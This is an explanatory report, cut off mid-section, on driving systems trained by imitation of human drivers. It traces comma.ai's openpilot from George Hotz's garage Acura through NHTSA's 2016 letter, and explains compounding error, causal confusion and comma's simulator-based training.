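# Driving systems trained by imitation on consumer hardware, and the evidence needed to trust them

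## What is an imitation-learning driving system, and what hardware does it use?

An imitation-learning driving system is software that steers a car, and often works its accelerator and brakes, by reproducing what human drivers did in recorded situations. Engineers collect many hours of video from human-driven cars, along with the drivers' steering and pedal movements, and fit a neural network to the recordings instead of writing rules for how to follow a bend or how much room to leave a lorry. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, which a training program sets from examples. Some of these systems run on consumer hardware, meaning cheap mass-market cameras and processors, without duplicate safety computers or lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. The clearest example is openpilot, free software from the San Diego company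 comma.ai, which runs on a small device stuck to the windscreen. Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which also relies on cameras, is the largest related system.

### A car built in a garage

comma.ai grew out of one car. In December 2015 the journalist Ashlee Vance reported in *Bloomberg Businessweek* that George Hotz, a programmer who had become famous as a teenager for unlocking the iPhone, had built a self-driving Acura in his garage. Hotz had bought the car, a 2016 ILX, only that October. According to The Truth About Cars' *George Hotz and Our Self-Driving Future* (2015), the parts cost about $20,000 on top of $30,000 for the car. They included a lidar on the roof, a camera at the front, a miniature desktop computer running Linux, and a connection to the CAN bus, the internal network over which a car's electronic units exchange messages.

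Jalopnik's *The First Guy To Hack An iPhone Built His Own Autonomous Car* reports that Hotz first connected a PC joystick to an Acura so that it controlled the throttle, steering and brakes. A computer could then send the car the same electronic commands. Next he drove the car himself, and the software learned from recordings of his driving. After about ten hours of this, the car could drive itself on a highway, but not in city traffic.

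Hotz told The Truth About Cars that the lidar on the roof served only to gather training data and that he switched it off when the system was driving. The system then relied on one camera, which cost about $575, and the Acura's factory radar. Hotz put the cost of the whole driving system at well under $1,000. The technology writer Brad Templeton rode in the car in February 2016. His *comma.ai's neural network car and the hot new technology in robocars* (2016) explains that the lidar supplied the true positions of other vehicles during training, so that the network could learn to find them from camera images alone. Hotz was proud of the low cost, and in an interview with the Society for Science, *Hacking a self-driving car*, he contrasted his off-the-shelf electronics with the millions that teams in the Grand Challenge, a US government contest for driverless vehicles, had spent on hardware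 and sensors.

Hotz also left out the rules because he believed nobody can write down what good driving is, so the only proper definition is a record of what drivers do. REINS's *Hotz* (2015), a blog post from a research project at Utrecht University, connects this to the philosophical distinction between knowing facts and knowing how. A person who can ride a bicycle, for example, learned by practice and usually cannot put the knowledge into words. Hotz told Reason that companies such as Waymo, then newly spun out of Google, wrote rules that did not match how people really drive, and that "the humans ain't changing to match the self-driving spec".

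A system that copies average drivers may also copy their bad habits. When Zaleski (2017) raised this concern in *This Man Wants To Open Source Your Car*, Hotz answered that the system would improve as comma gathered more data. That answer is incomplete, because more data helps with situations that were rare in the recordings but does not correct a fault that most drivers share.

Within days of the Bloomberg story, Tesla published a different objection in *Correction to article* (2015). It said a system like the Acura's "may work as a limited demo on a known stretch of road", and that Tesla had had such a system two years earlier. The hard part, according to Tesla, was then debugging the system over millions of miles of widely differing roads. Tesla wrote that getting a learned system to be 99% correct was relatively easy, but getting it to 99.9999%, "where it ultimately needs to be", was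 vastly harder.

Tesla had a stake in the dispute, since Hotz had been talking to Elon Musk about replacing part of its Autopilot and was now boasting that he could beat its supplier, but its argument is still a good one. Going from 99% to 99.9999% means cutting errors from one in a hundred to one in a million, a factor of 10,000. Tesla did not say, however, what the percentages counted. If a system makes a decision on each of 20 camera images a second, one error in a million comes to one roughly every 14 hours of driving. That would be intolerable if every error caused a crash, but most would not. Templeton suggested that a safe car might make a dangerous mistake perhaps once in a million miles, or about 2.7 billion frames of video, and pointed out that missing an object in one frame does no harm if the system finds it in the next. A high percentage of correct outputs therefore does not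 establish how many miles a car will drive between crashes.

### From recording to steering

Imitation learning trains a model to reproduce what human drivers did. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, is supervised learning on camera images, each paired with what the driver did at that moment.

When a lane bends to the left, the windscreen camera records white lines curving to the left, and at the same instant a sensor records that the driver has turned the wheel 6 degrees to the left. The image and the angle make one training example. Given the image, an untrained network might output 1 degree to the right. The training program computes the error, 7 degrees, and slightly changes each of the network's adjustable values in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over a huge number of images. If the training works, the network will output a sensible angle for a left-hand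 bend that appears nowhere in the recordings, although no programmer has defined what a lane line is.

In symbols, let $o_i$ be the camera's record at moment $i$ and $a_i$ the human's action. The network is a function $\pi_\theta$ whose adjustable values are $\theta$, and behaviour cloning looks for the values that make the average error over all $N$ examples as small as possible:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert \pi_\theta(o_i) - a_i \rVert^2$$

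The squared error here is one common choice among several. Training produces the driving policy, a function that turns recent observations into steering and acceleration.

*Good Data Is All Imitation Learning Needs* (2024) states the aim more compactly, as a learner's policy that approximates an expert's, $\pi^L \approx \pi^*$. The expert in that paper is a simulator program with access to the exact position and speed of every vehicle, while the learner receives only sensor data, so the learner can lack information that the expert acted on. Human drivers have a milder version of the same advantage. A driver may slow down because of a siren or something seen in the mirror, and a recording from a forward camera then shows the braking but not the cause.

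In *Learning a Driving Simulator*, Santana and Hotz (2016) described comma's approach as an agent that "learns to clone driver behaviors". They released 7.25 hours of such recordings, made in an Acura ILX with a camera on the windscreen. The camera took 20 pictures a second while other sensors logged speed, steering angle and position, and software matched these readings to the pictures by time stamp. This produced about 522,000 images, each with a matching steering angle. Such examples are easy to collect because people produce them by driving.

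Engineers call a driving system end-to-end when it is trained as a whole, from sensor input to driving output, without hand-designed stages for perception and planning. The usual alternative is a modular system, in which one component finds the lanes and vehicles, another predicts where the vehicles will go, and a third plans a path. Engineers can inspect what each component passes to the next. In *Level 2 Autonomous Driving on a Single Device*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2022) analyzed openpilot, rebuilt its main network and tested both versions on roads in Shanghai. They concluded that the end-to-end design was the key to openpilot's success on so little hardware. Openpilot's network takes in camera images and outputs a path for the car to follow, along with the positions of lane lines and the vehicle ahead.

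The engineers give up the ability to explain the system's errors. Templeton found the Acura "both interesting and frightening" because its developers would generally not know why the network made an error. They could add training data until the error went away, and replay old recordings to look for new errors, but they could not trace the original error to a faulty line of code.

### Earlier cars that learned from examples

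The method predates Hotz's work. In 1989 Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University described ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a converted van. It took in a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels and a coarser grid of distances from a laser range finder. Pomerleau trained it on 1,200 simulated road images, each labelled with the correct steering direction. The network then drove the van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second. Later versions learned from a few minutes of human driving, which is behaviour cloning as the term is now used.

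The idea came back when computers could train much larger networks on full camera images. In 2016 Mariusz Bojarski and colleagues at the chip maker Nvidia built the network later known as PilotNet. *Ignition* (2018), a paper that applied the same approach to simulated cars, reports that PilotNet learned to steer from 72 hours of driving data, using a single front-facing camera. It controlled only the steering, on highways and ordinary local roads. Nvidia argued that intermediate steps such as lane detection suit human interpretation, which "doesn't automatically guarantee maximum system performance". It also argued that a network free to choose its own internal features could be both smaller and better.

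Training datasets have since grown much larger. Chen and colleagues cite comma's statement that it trained its 2022-era model on a million minutes of video, or nearly 17,000 hours. Nvidia used 72 hours, and Hotz used about ten for his first demonstration.

### The comma one and NHTSA's letter

Hotz planned to turn the Acura into a product, the comma one, which would cost $999, replace the rear-view mirror in certain Hondas and go on sale before the end of 2016. In a blog post quoted in Quartz's *Self-driving car startup cancels first product because dealing with regulators and lawyers*, he presented it as "an advanced driver assistance system" rather than a self-driving car. He said it did the same two jobs as the Honda's own equipment, staying in a lane and keeping a distance from the car ahead, but much better.

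The distinction matters in law, and the industry expresses it in levels of driving automation, which SAE International, an engineering standards body, numbers from 0 to 5. At Level 1 the system either steers or controls speed. At Level 2 it does both, but a human must supervise at all times and is still the driver. At Level 3 the system does all the driving while engaged and nobody has to watch the road, but a person must take over when alerted. A Level 4 system doesn't need that person within the conditions it was designed for, and a Level 5 system would drive anywhere a human could. In this report, "driver-assistance system" means Level 2, and "automated driving system" means Level 3 and above. Hotz had already relied on the difference in January 2016, when California's motor vehicle department sent him a cease-and-desist letter. He replied that the state's rules did not apply to a device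 that required constant monitoring by the driver, according to Fortune's *This Self-Driving Car Startup Just Shelved Its Device* (2016).

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which investigates vehicle defects and can order recalls, nevertheless sent a letter dated 27 October 2016 containing 15 questions. Tatarevic (2016) printed and discussed each one in *These Are The 15 Questions That Caused George Hotz to Cancel*. Several were routine, such as how the owner installs the device and when sales would begin. But NHTSA also asked what Hotz had done to make sure that the comma one would not interfere with the rest of the car, and what would happen if somebody plugged it into an unsupported model.

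Question 4 asked on which types of road, in which areas, at what speeds, in what traffic and in what weather or light the device could operate safely. Engineers call the conditions in which a system is meant to work its operational design domain. Question 5 asked for the testing or analysis behind the answer. The maker of a product with hand-written rules can answer partly by reading the rules, but a driving policy learned from recordings has no written rules to read, so its maker has to find out by experiment where it works.

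Hotz did not answer. The next day he announced on Twitter that the comma one was cancelled. He complained that the agency had opened with threats without trying to talk to him, and wrote that dealing with regulators and lawyers "isn't worth it."

Accounts differ on how threatening the letter was. Zaleski later wrote that NHTSA had threatened daily fines if comma put untested technology on the road. But in the text that Tatarevic printed, the fine of $21,000 a day was for failing to reply by 10 November, and Jalopnik's *Hacker GeoHotz Kills $999 Comma One Self-Driving Car Kit* described it the same way. NHTSA "strongly" encouraged Hotz to delay sales until he could ensure that the product was safe and, as Fortune reported, warned that it could prohibit sales if it found a defect. It did not order him to cancel anything. Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicle Company Shuts Down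 in Fear of Regulation* argued that the agency wanted the same from comma as from every other company, and suggested that having to sign the answers under oath may have helped to scare Hotz off. Tatarevic thought that he could have finished the whole reply in a day, though a good answer to question 5 would probably have taken longer.

A month later comma published openpilot as open-source code, along with plans for Neo, a smartphone-based device that owners could build themselves. By August 2017, Hotz told Zaleski, 73 drivers were using openpilot, and more than 1,000 people ran a dash-cam app that sent comma their recordings. Together they had supplied over a million miles of driving data.

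### The device on the windscreen

comma went back to selling hardware, but it kept the software separate. Its present device is the comma four. The shop page, *comma four*, states that the device "does not ship with software capable of controlling a car"; the buyer installs openpilot, or one of the many modified versions that other people maintain. In early December 2026 the price was $799, down from the $999 that comma had planned to charge for the comma one ten years before.

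The device has three cameras. Two wide-angle cameras, one facing the road and the other facing the cabin, together cover 360 degrees, and a narrow-angle camera captures distant objects ahead. An infrared lamp lights the cabin at night so that the software can check whether the driver is paying attention. The processor is a Qualcomm Snapdragon 845, a chip from 2018 smartphones, with extra cooling to keep it running at full speed on a hot windscreen. The device also has motion sensors, satellite positioning, a mobile data connection and storage for ten hours of video.

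The device's modest computer limits the size of the network it can run. Chen and colleagues found that the image-processing core of openpilot's model had 9.2 million adjustable values, compared with 25 million in a network researchers commonly use for similar work, and needed about a quarter of the arithmetic. To get around this limit, comma now sells chestnut, an add-on that starts at $249 and connects a desktop graphics card to the comma four. The first driving model comma built for chestnut has a billion adjustable values, 30 times as many as the model that runs on the device alone.

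The comma four has no steering motor or brakes of its own, so it uses the car's. According to the *comma four Setup Guide*, the owner removes the trim behind the rear-view mirror, unplugs the car's driver-assistance camera and connects a harness between the camera and the car, which takes about 15 minutes. openpilot can then read the car's speed and steering angle from the CAN bus and send commands to the same electronic controllers that the manufacturer's lane-keeping and cruise control use. It therefore works only on cars that already have such features, and now supports more than 350 models.

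How much openpilot controls depends on the car. *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), says that on some cars openpilot controls both steering and speed, while on others it only keeps the car in its lane and the factory cruise control follows and brakes for traffic. The car can also impose other limits. For the Acura ILX, the model Hotz started with, comma's compatibility list *openpilot supports 325+ vehicles* gives a minimum speed of 26 mph and warns that the car may not manage tight turns.

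Radar use varies in the same way. The Phoenix report correctly describes the comma four device as relying wholly on cameras, like Tesla's system. But Chen and colleagues found that openpilot also used the car's existing radar, and where the factory cruise control still controls speed, it continues to use any radar it has.

Tesla listed radar and ultrasonic sensors among Autopilot's equipment in its 2015 reply to Hotz, but began to drop radar in 2021. Waymo, which carries paying passengers without a human driver, instead combines cameras with lidar and radar in the sixth-generation car it described in 2024, so that one kind of sensor can compensate for the weaknesses of another.

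| | comma four | Tesla, customer cars | Waymo, sixth generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outward-facing cameras | 2 | about 8 | 13 |
| Radar | the car's own, on some models | not used | 6 |
| Lidar | none | none | 4 |
| Computer | phone processor, optional graphics card | Tesla's own driving computer | purpose-built, with backup systems |
| Who watches the road | the driver | the driver | no one in the car |

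Cost explains much of the difference. Chen and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a powerful driving computer with a full range of sensors usually cost more than $10,000. They also found that the cheap device did most of what a Level 2 system should on highways and other simple roads. On some city streets, such as two-way roads without lane markings, the driver had to step in to avoid a collision.

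comma's fleet is small beside Tesla's, but no longer a hobby. In October 2026 凤凰网 reported that the company's website claimed more than 30,000 cars on the road and more than 400 million miles. NHTSA had opened an investigation into the devices the month before. The mileage needs some care. comma counts miles driven in cars with its device, and when its total stood at a little over 100 million it put the share with openpilot engaged at 56%. A person was driving for the rest.

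### What "pure" means

People who favour this approach sometimes speak of pure imitation or pure end-to-end driving. In a strictly pure system, the only thing between the cameras and the controls would be a driving policy trained on human driving. It would have no hand-written rules, such as a programmed following distance, a limit on how sharply the car may steer, or a routine for stopping at a red light.

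Hotz's Acura came close, but Templeton noted "a bit of control logic" around its network. Its training wasn't pure imitation either, because the network learned where other cars were from lidar, as well as how the driver had responded to them. Early versions of openpilot learned to steer but controlled the accelerator and brakes with conventional code that read the car's radar. In the release announcement *openpilot 0.11*, comma says its first models that made no reference to lane lines or any other hand-coded features date from 2021.

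The company's claims are narrower than the word "pure" suggests. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025), comma's research paper on its training method, reports policies that learned basic driving "without any engineered behaviors during training". The claim is about training, and the paper covers only steering, leaving speed to future work. On the road, openpilot processes the network's output with other software before sending commands to the car. In cars whose factory cruise control still handles speed, the learned policy steers and the manufacturer's code controls the braking.

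## Why does a model that copies human drivers drift into situations they never showed it?

Behaviour cloning trains a model on recordings of human drivers, and competent drivers spend nearly all their time near the middle of the lane. Once the model is steering, its own actions affect what the camera records next. If it steers slightly too far to the right on a straight road, the next image shows the lane from a position that is rare in the recordings. The model has had less training on such images, so its next error is likely to be larger and to take the car even further from the recorded positions. Researchers call this compounding error. It is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the situations in the training data and those met in use.

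Imitation learning for driving has had this problem from the start. Pomerleau noticed it when ALVINN began to learn from a human driver (*Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*). The driver kept the van in the middle of the road, so the training data had no examples of steering back there, which a less careful driver would have provided.

### How fast the errors can grow

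Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Divide a drive into $T$ steps, with one decision at each, and suppose that on a human's drive the model decides wrongly at a fraction $\epsilon$ of the steps. A bad step costs at most 1. If $J(\pi)$ is the expected total cost when the model drives and $J(\pi^*)$ the cost when the human drives, then

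$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

Until its first mistake, the model has done what the human would have done, so the car is in a situation like those in the recordings and the error rate $\epsilon$ applies. The chance of at least one mistake over $T$ steps is therefore at most $T\epsilon$. After a mistake, the car may be somewhere no human drove, where $\epsilon$ no longer applies. At worst, the model gets every remaining step wrong, for a total of at most $T$ mistakes. Multiplying this total by the chance of a first mistake gives an upper bound of $T^2\epsilon$ on the expected number of mistakes.

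Suppose a model makes 5 decisions a second for 60 seconds, so that $T = 300$, and errs once in a thousand steps. The chance of a mistake during the minute is at most 0.3, and the penalty for a mistake is at most 300, so the expected penalty is at most 90. A program that labels 300 unrelated photographs with the same error rate makes 0.3 mistakes on average, because a wrong label does not change the next photograph.

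The 90 is an upper bound, since the argument counts the full 300 steps as mistakes even when the first mistake comes at the end. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example from sequence prediction for which the expected number of mistakes can be calculated exactly. With these values it is about 37, still more than a hundred times 0.3. They also point out that the bound can't be improved in general, because in some problems the number of mistakes grows with the square of $T$. Driving need not be one of those problems. The worst case assumes that the model never recovers, but a model that has learned to steer back to the middle of the lane can soon correct a mistake.

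### Showing the model how to recover

Pomerleau taught ALVINN to recover from errors by training it on altered camera images. For every camera image, software made 14 more, shifted by up to 1.25 metres and rotated by up to 6 degrees, as if the van were off to one side or pointing the wrong way. The software labelled each copy with the steering that would bring the van back to the driver's path. With these copies, ALVINN could learn a new road in about five minutes.

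Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, used the same idea for PilotNet, Nvidia's steering network. They put three cameras behind the windscreen of the data-collection car, so the left and right ones recorded real off-centre views. The team first checked that a network could tell which camera had taken an image, according to *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020). Software warped the nearest image to simulate the positions in between and all the rotations, then labelled each result with steering that would return the car to its proper place within two seconds. The warping treats everything below the horizon as flat ground, which distorts cars, poles and trees, but Bojarski and colleagues found that this did little harm to training.

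On a typical trip from Nvidia's office in Holmdel, New Jersey, the car steered itself about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another. It also drove 10 miles of a divided highway without a takeover. In its simulator tests, Nvidia counted six seconds for each takeover, and on that basis 98% means one takeover every five minutes. Warped images can show the car shifted sideways in its lane, but not how traffic would have reacted if the model had braked too late.

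Ross and colleagues proposed a more general remedy, DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. Engineers first train a policy on the expert's recordings. They then let that policy act, record the situations it gets into, and ask the expert what the right action would have been in each. They add the answers to the dataset, train a new policy on all of it, and repeat. The error rate $\epsilon$ is now measured on the situations the model itself reaches. If the expert could recover from any single mistake with an added loss of at most $u$, the total added loss is about $uT\epsilon$, which grows in proportion to the length of the drive. In the example above, with $u = 5$, that is 1.5 instead of 90.

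The method worked well in a racing game, where leaving the track does no harm. Early policies make the most mistakes, and on a real road somebody has to sit in the car while they drive. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) note in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* that it may not be possible to put a human driver into the dangerous situations that a half-trained model would reach. Labelling is also awkward, because people steer by watching the effect of what they have just done, and they get no such feedback when they supply steering angles for a car that isn't responding to them.

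Off-policy training uses situations that human drivers reached, while on-policy training uses situations that the model's own actions led to. DAgger is on-policy. comma does its on-policy training in a simulator, where the model's mistakes can't hurt anyone.

### Does the error have to grow?

Later theory makes the picture less bleak in some respects and worse in others. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that behaviour cloning can avoid the quadratic growth. The older argument adds up $T$ separate chances of a mistake. Foster and colleagues instead put a limit on the chance that a whole drive contains any mistake at all. They assume that training minimises the logarithmic loss, which penalises a model more heavily the lower the probability it gave to what the expert actually did. The limit then depends on the number $n$ of recorded drives and on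 the size of $\Pi$, the set of policies that the model could represent, but not on how long each drive lasts. A mistake still costs at most $T$, so the extra cost is on the order of

$$\frac{T\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

This grows in proportion to $T$, as DAgger's does. They also proved that, under the same conditions, no method that consults the expert during training can do better in general.

The result depends on three conditions. The model must use the same parameters at every step, as ordinary driving networks do. The expert must always do the same thing in the same situation, but people don't, and when the expert varies, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of $T$. The set $\Pi$ must also contain the expert's own policy, which is impossible when drivers respond to things the camera does not record. In the paper's experiments, imitators did no worse on longer tasks,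 which supports the theory, but the tasks were a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and the experts were trained programs.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) observes that both earlier analyses count a step as correct only if the model's action matches the expert's exactly. That makes sense for moves in a board game, but a steering angle can take any value in a range. If the driver chose 6 degrees and the model outputs 6.01, the step counts as a mistake, so even a good model will be wrong at practically every step.

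Simchowitz and colleagues measured error by distance and found problems in which it grows exponentially. In these problems, the error while driving for $T$ steps is at least proportional to $1.05^T$ times the error on the expert's data, up to a fixed cap. Before the cap, that factor is about 130 after 100 steps and over 2 million after 300. This can happen even in a stable system, where disturbances die away by themselves. The result covers every training method that uses only the expert's recordings and produces a smooth policy whose randomness, if any, doesn't depend on the situation. In the proof, the recordings fit two different systems equally well, and the reactions that steady one of them unsettle the other.

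Simchowitz and his colleagues constructed these problems to be hard, so their theorem does not establish that lane keeping is one of them. It does explain why some practical tricks work. They also prove that plain behaviour cloning keeps the error under control if the expert's data are spread widely enough around the usual path, and shifted images help spread them. Another trick is action chunking, in which the model commits to several actions at a time. In a simulation of one hard problem, ordinary behaviour cloning built up large errors, while a more elaborate policy that chose 4 or 8 actions at once did much better.

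*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that chunking helps when the system is stable without any control. A car is not stable in this sense, because it does not return to its lane when the driver stops steering. The other practice the paper analyses looks more suitable for driving. Software disturbs the expert's actions during some of the recordings, so those recordings include the expert's corrections.

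### Learning the wrong cue

A model can also learn the wrong lesson from good driving. De Haan and colleagues imagine a camera that records both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light almost perfectly indicates whether the driver is braking, so a model can score very well on the recordings by braking when the light is on. That model will then fail to brake for a pedestrian, because the light comes on only after braking starts. A model trained with the dashboard covered has less information but drives better.

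De Haan and colleagues called this causal misidentification, and most researchers now call it causal confusion. Pomerleau found a real case decades earlier. ALVINN learned to drive along a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch on the right, but it swerved from side to side when driving in the opposite direction. The network had been steering mainly by the ditch, which was now on the left.

De Haan and colleagues tested this idea on two simple control tasks and three Atari games by training pairs of identical networks on the same demonstrations. One network in each pair also received the expert's previous action, which in the games appeared as a small symbol on the screen. Both networks predicted the expert's actions in unseen demonstrations almost perfectly. But when they had to act on their own, the network that received the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to do as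 well as the other or failed completely. In Pong, it played worse even though it predicted the expert's actions more accurately.

They found the same pattern in results that Dequan Wang and colleagues had obtained in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A model that received the car's recent path predicted human driving better than one that did not, but when driving in the game it covered about half the distance (144.92 against 268.95 on the study's measure) and needed more than twice as many interventions (2.94 against 1.30). It also averaged more collisions (6.49 against 3.38), although the collision counts varied so widely that this difference is uncertain.

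Driving changes so slowly that, at 20 images a second, a driver's steering angle is nearly always close to what it was one image earlier. A model can therefore match the recordings closely by repeating the previous action, without ever reacting to anything new. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem. Removing past images isn't a satisfactory solution, because a model needs more than one image to judge how fast other cars are moving.

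Ordinary training scores do not reveal the fault. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes confused models as having low error in open loop, where a program compares their outputs with a recording, but performing poorly in closed loop, where their actions change what they see next. As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues proposed training one network that can work with any subset of its inputs, then letting it act, or consulting an expert, to find which subset gives the best results. This took only tens of trial runs on the two control tasks, but they did not try it on realistic driving. Researchers are still looking for a practical remedy. *GABRIL* (2025), for example, uses records of where people were looking to direct the network's attention to what matters.

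### Cars that will not set off again

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found a form of causal confusion they called the inertia problem. In the recordings, a car waiting at a red light is almost always still waiting a moment later. A model that receives its own speed as an input can learn to associate standing still with not accelerating, so it remains stationary after it stops.

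The study used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The expert driver was a program that knew the position of everything in the simulated town, while the model received one camera image, the car's speed and a direction such as "turn left". The study's test, NoCrash, had 25 routes at each of three levels of traffic, in both the training town and a new one, and in both familiar and unfamiliar weather. A run succeeded if the car reached its destination in time without a collision.

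More training data made some results worse. On empty roads in the new town and new weather, a model trained on 10 hours of driving succeeded in 90.67% of runs, while one trained on 100 hours succeeded in 55.33%. The share of runs that timed out rose from 4% to 42%. In moderate traffic, success fell from 56.67% to 42.67%. Codevilla and colleagues separately counted runs in which the car had stood still for at least the last eight seconds, and these also became more common as the training data grew.

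More data doesn't always make such a model worse. On empty roads in the new town with familiar weather, the 100-hour model did slightly better than the 10-hour model, with 72.33% against 66%, and in the training town the two were about equal. All the recordings came from one small town with 2.9 km of road, so the extra 90 hours added a lot of repetition, including time spent at red lights, and little variety.

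As a partial remedy, the researchers also trained the network to estimate the car's speed from the image, so that it would rely less on the speed reading. With 10 hours of data, this raised the success rate in the new town and weather from 66% to 90% on empty roads, but only from 54% to 56% in moderate traffic, and some cars still stalled. The results also depended heavily on chance. When the researchers trained two models that differed only in the random numbers used in training, one hit other vehicles more often and the other tended to stop for no reason. A good result from a single trained model is therefore weak evidence for the training method.

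### What the demonstrations cover

If 90 more hours of similar driving can do harm, the choice of what to record may matter more than the amount. Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, began with about seven minutes of manual driving, which was enough for a model to follow the road, though about one run in ten ended in a collision. After a stage of broader recording, Kieto collected data systematically. A program went through every starting point on two maps, worked out which turns were possible at the next junction, and had CARLA's autopilot drive for 30 seconds from a slightly randomised position. The program kept a recording only if the car had made one of the possible turns and more examples of that turn were still needed.

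This produced 448 recordings, or about 3.3 hours. The resulting model drove for hours without a collision, both on routes it had trained on and on new ones, and it also drove in a town it had never seen. It made 20 decisions a second, or 72,000 an hour, so the worst case of Ross and Bagnell's bound does not occur in every system. Kieto also saw the car leave the road and return, although the recordings contained no such recoveries. The autopilot started each recording up to 25 cm and 3 degrees off, and its small corrections may have taught the model to recover, but Kieto did not test this.

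The study is weaker evidence about coverage than it appears. Kieto watched the closed-loop runs but did not log them, and never compared models trained on different selections of the data. The amount of data, its variety and the expert all changed together between the first stage and the last. Even in the balanced set, 89% of the training examples showed straight driving, because a 30-second recording of a turn is mostly straight road, and the model's error on right turns was about twice as large. The model also had simulated lidar and a list of points along the middle of the lane ahead, taken from the simulator's map, neither of which a windscreen device has. There was no other traffic on the roads, so the runs could not show whether the model had learned to brake for another car.

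## How does openpilot learn to drive without hand-written driving rules?

comma ran into compounding error with its earliest models. Writing as geohot (2023), in *Imitation Learning*, George Hotz recalled that a network trained only to predict the human's steering angle would drive for perhaps ten seconds before it drifted to one side of the lane. comma's first remedy was another network, which located the lane lines. If distances to the right of the car count as positive, and so does steering to the left, the corrected command was

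$$\text{steering} = f_{\text{steer}}(o_t) - \alpha \cdot \frac{x_{\text{left}} + x_{\text{right}}}{2}$$

Here $o_t$ is the current image, $x_{\text{left}}$ and $x_{\text{right}}$ are the positions of the two lines, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. In a lane 3.6 metres wide, a car half a metre right of centre has the left line at −2.3 m and the right line at 1.3 m. Their average is −0.5 m, so the formula adds $0.5\alpha$ of steering to the left.

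The first version of openpilot worked roughly like this. The correction is a hand-written rule, though, and it needs a network that can identify lane lines. People at comma called lane lines the company's "original sin". As geohot points out, they have no clear definition, whereas a simple sensor can measure a steering angle.

According to Harald Schäfer, then comma's head of autonomy, comma released its first model that steered well without lane lines as an option in March 2021 and made it the default in July 2022 (Schäfer (2024), in *Autonomy*). The new models were trained in a simulator, where they made their own mistakes and were given the correct action for each one. This kind of training needs camera images from positions where no human drove and a way to work out what a good driver would do there.

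### Video, poses and actions

comma builds both from recordings that its users upload. For *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, the company used up to 400,000 one-minute recordings, or about 6,700 hours, and took five images from each second. Software also estimated the car's pose at each image, meaning its position in three dimensions and its rotation about three axes, by combining satellite positioning with the movement visible in the video.

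The driving policy has the form

$$\pi: h_T \mapsto p(a_{T+1} \mid h_T), \qquad h_T = \big((o_1,a_1),\dots,(o_T,a_T)\big)$$

The history $h_T$ contains the images $o$ and actions $a$ up to the present, and the policy outputs a probability for each possible next action. An action consists of an acceleration and a curvature, which is 1 divided by the radius of the bend the car should follow.

The policy consists of two neural networks. A feature extractor condenses the camera images into a short list of numbers, and a small network turns the last two seconds of these numbers into an action. The extractor is trained first, on ordinary recordings, to predict lane lines, road edges, the vehicle ahead and the car's future path. comma then freezes its weights, and only the small network learns in the simulator. openpilot shows the predicted lane lines on the screen but does not steer by them. The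 policy does, however, steer by features that comma trained partly to find lane lines.

The simulator also includes a vehicle model, a program that calculates how a car will move in response to an action. It accounts for effects such as wind and the delay before the steering responds. It can also run in reverse to calculate the action needed to follow a chosen path.

### Moving the camera in a recorded image

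comma's older simulator started from a recorded image and a depth map, an estimate of the distance to whatever appears in each pixel. Together these place every pixel at a point in space, and software can draw the same points as a camera half a metre to the right would see them. comma calls this reprojective simulation. It is more realistic than the flat-ground warping that Nvidia used for PilotNet.

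It still has serious faults. The depth estimates contain errors, and software has to invent whatever was hidden in the original image, such as the road behind a parked van. Reflections and headlight beams appear in the wrong places, most noticeably at night. Other vehicles repeat their recorded movements even if the simulated car swerves towards them and a real driver would have reacted.

The distortion also grows as the simulated car moves away from the recorded one, so comma typically kept the two less than 4 metres apart. That is enough room to practise staying in a lane, but a policy that brakes just 1 metre per second squared harder than the human did will be 4 metres behind in under three seconds. The simulator was therefore much less useful for teaching speed control.

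The worst fault for training is that a policy can infer the correct steering from the distortion. Suppose that moving the camera to the right always leaves a smear beside parked cars, and that the smear gets wider the further the camera moves. A policy can then learn to steer left in proportion to the smear's width. It will do very well in the simulator without learning to judge its position from the road, and it will fail in a real car, where there are no smears. comma calls this cheating. It resembles the causal confusion that de Haan and colleagues described, in which a policy relies on the brake light on the dashboard.

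comma's main defence was to restrict what the feature extractor could pass on. During training, software adds random noise to the extractor's output, which limits the amount of information each number can carry to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1+\mathrm{SNR}) \text{ bits}$$

where SNR is the strength of the signal divided by the strength of the noise. If the two are equally strong, each number carries half a bit. comma set the total limit at roughly 700 bits, about as much as 88 characters of plain text. An uncompressed colour image of 128 by 256 pixels takes up more than a thousand times as much. With so little room, the extractor has to keep what matters most for its predictions, such as the shape of the road, and faint traces of image processing tend to get lost.

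The limit can also remove useful detail. According to *openpilot 0.11*, the alternative was to write more code to improve the simulator. Any change that made the policy better at reading images might also make it better at cheating, and this held back the driving models for years.

### A simulator that predicts the next image

A world model replaces the geometry with a neural network that has learned from video what the camera is likely to see next. It receives the past images and poses, along with the pose that the car is about to reach, and predicts the image from there:

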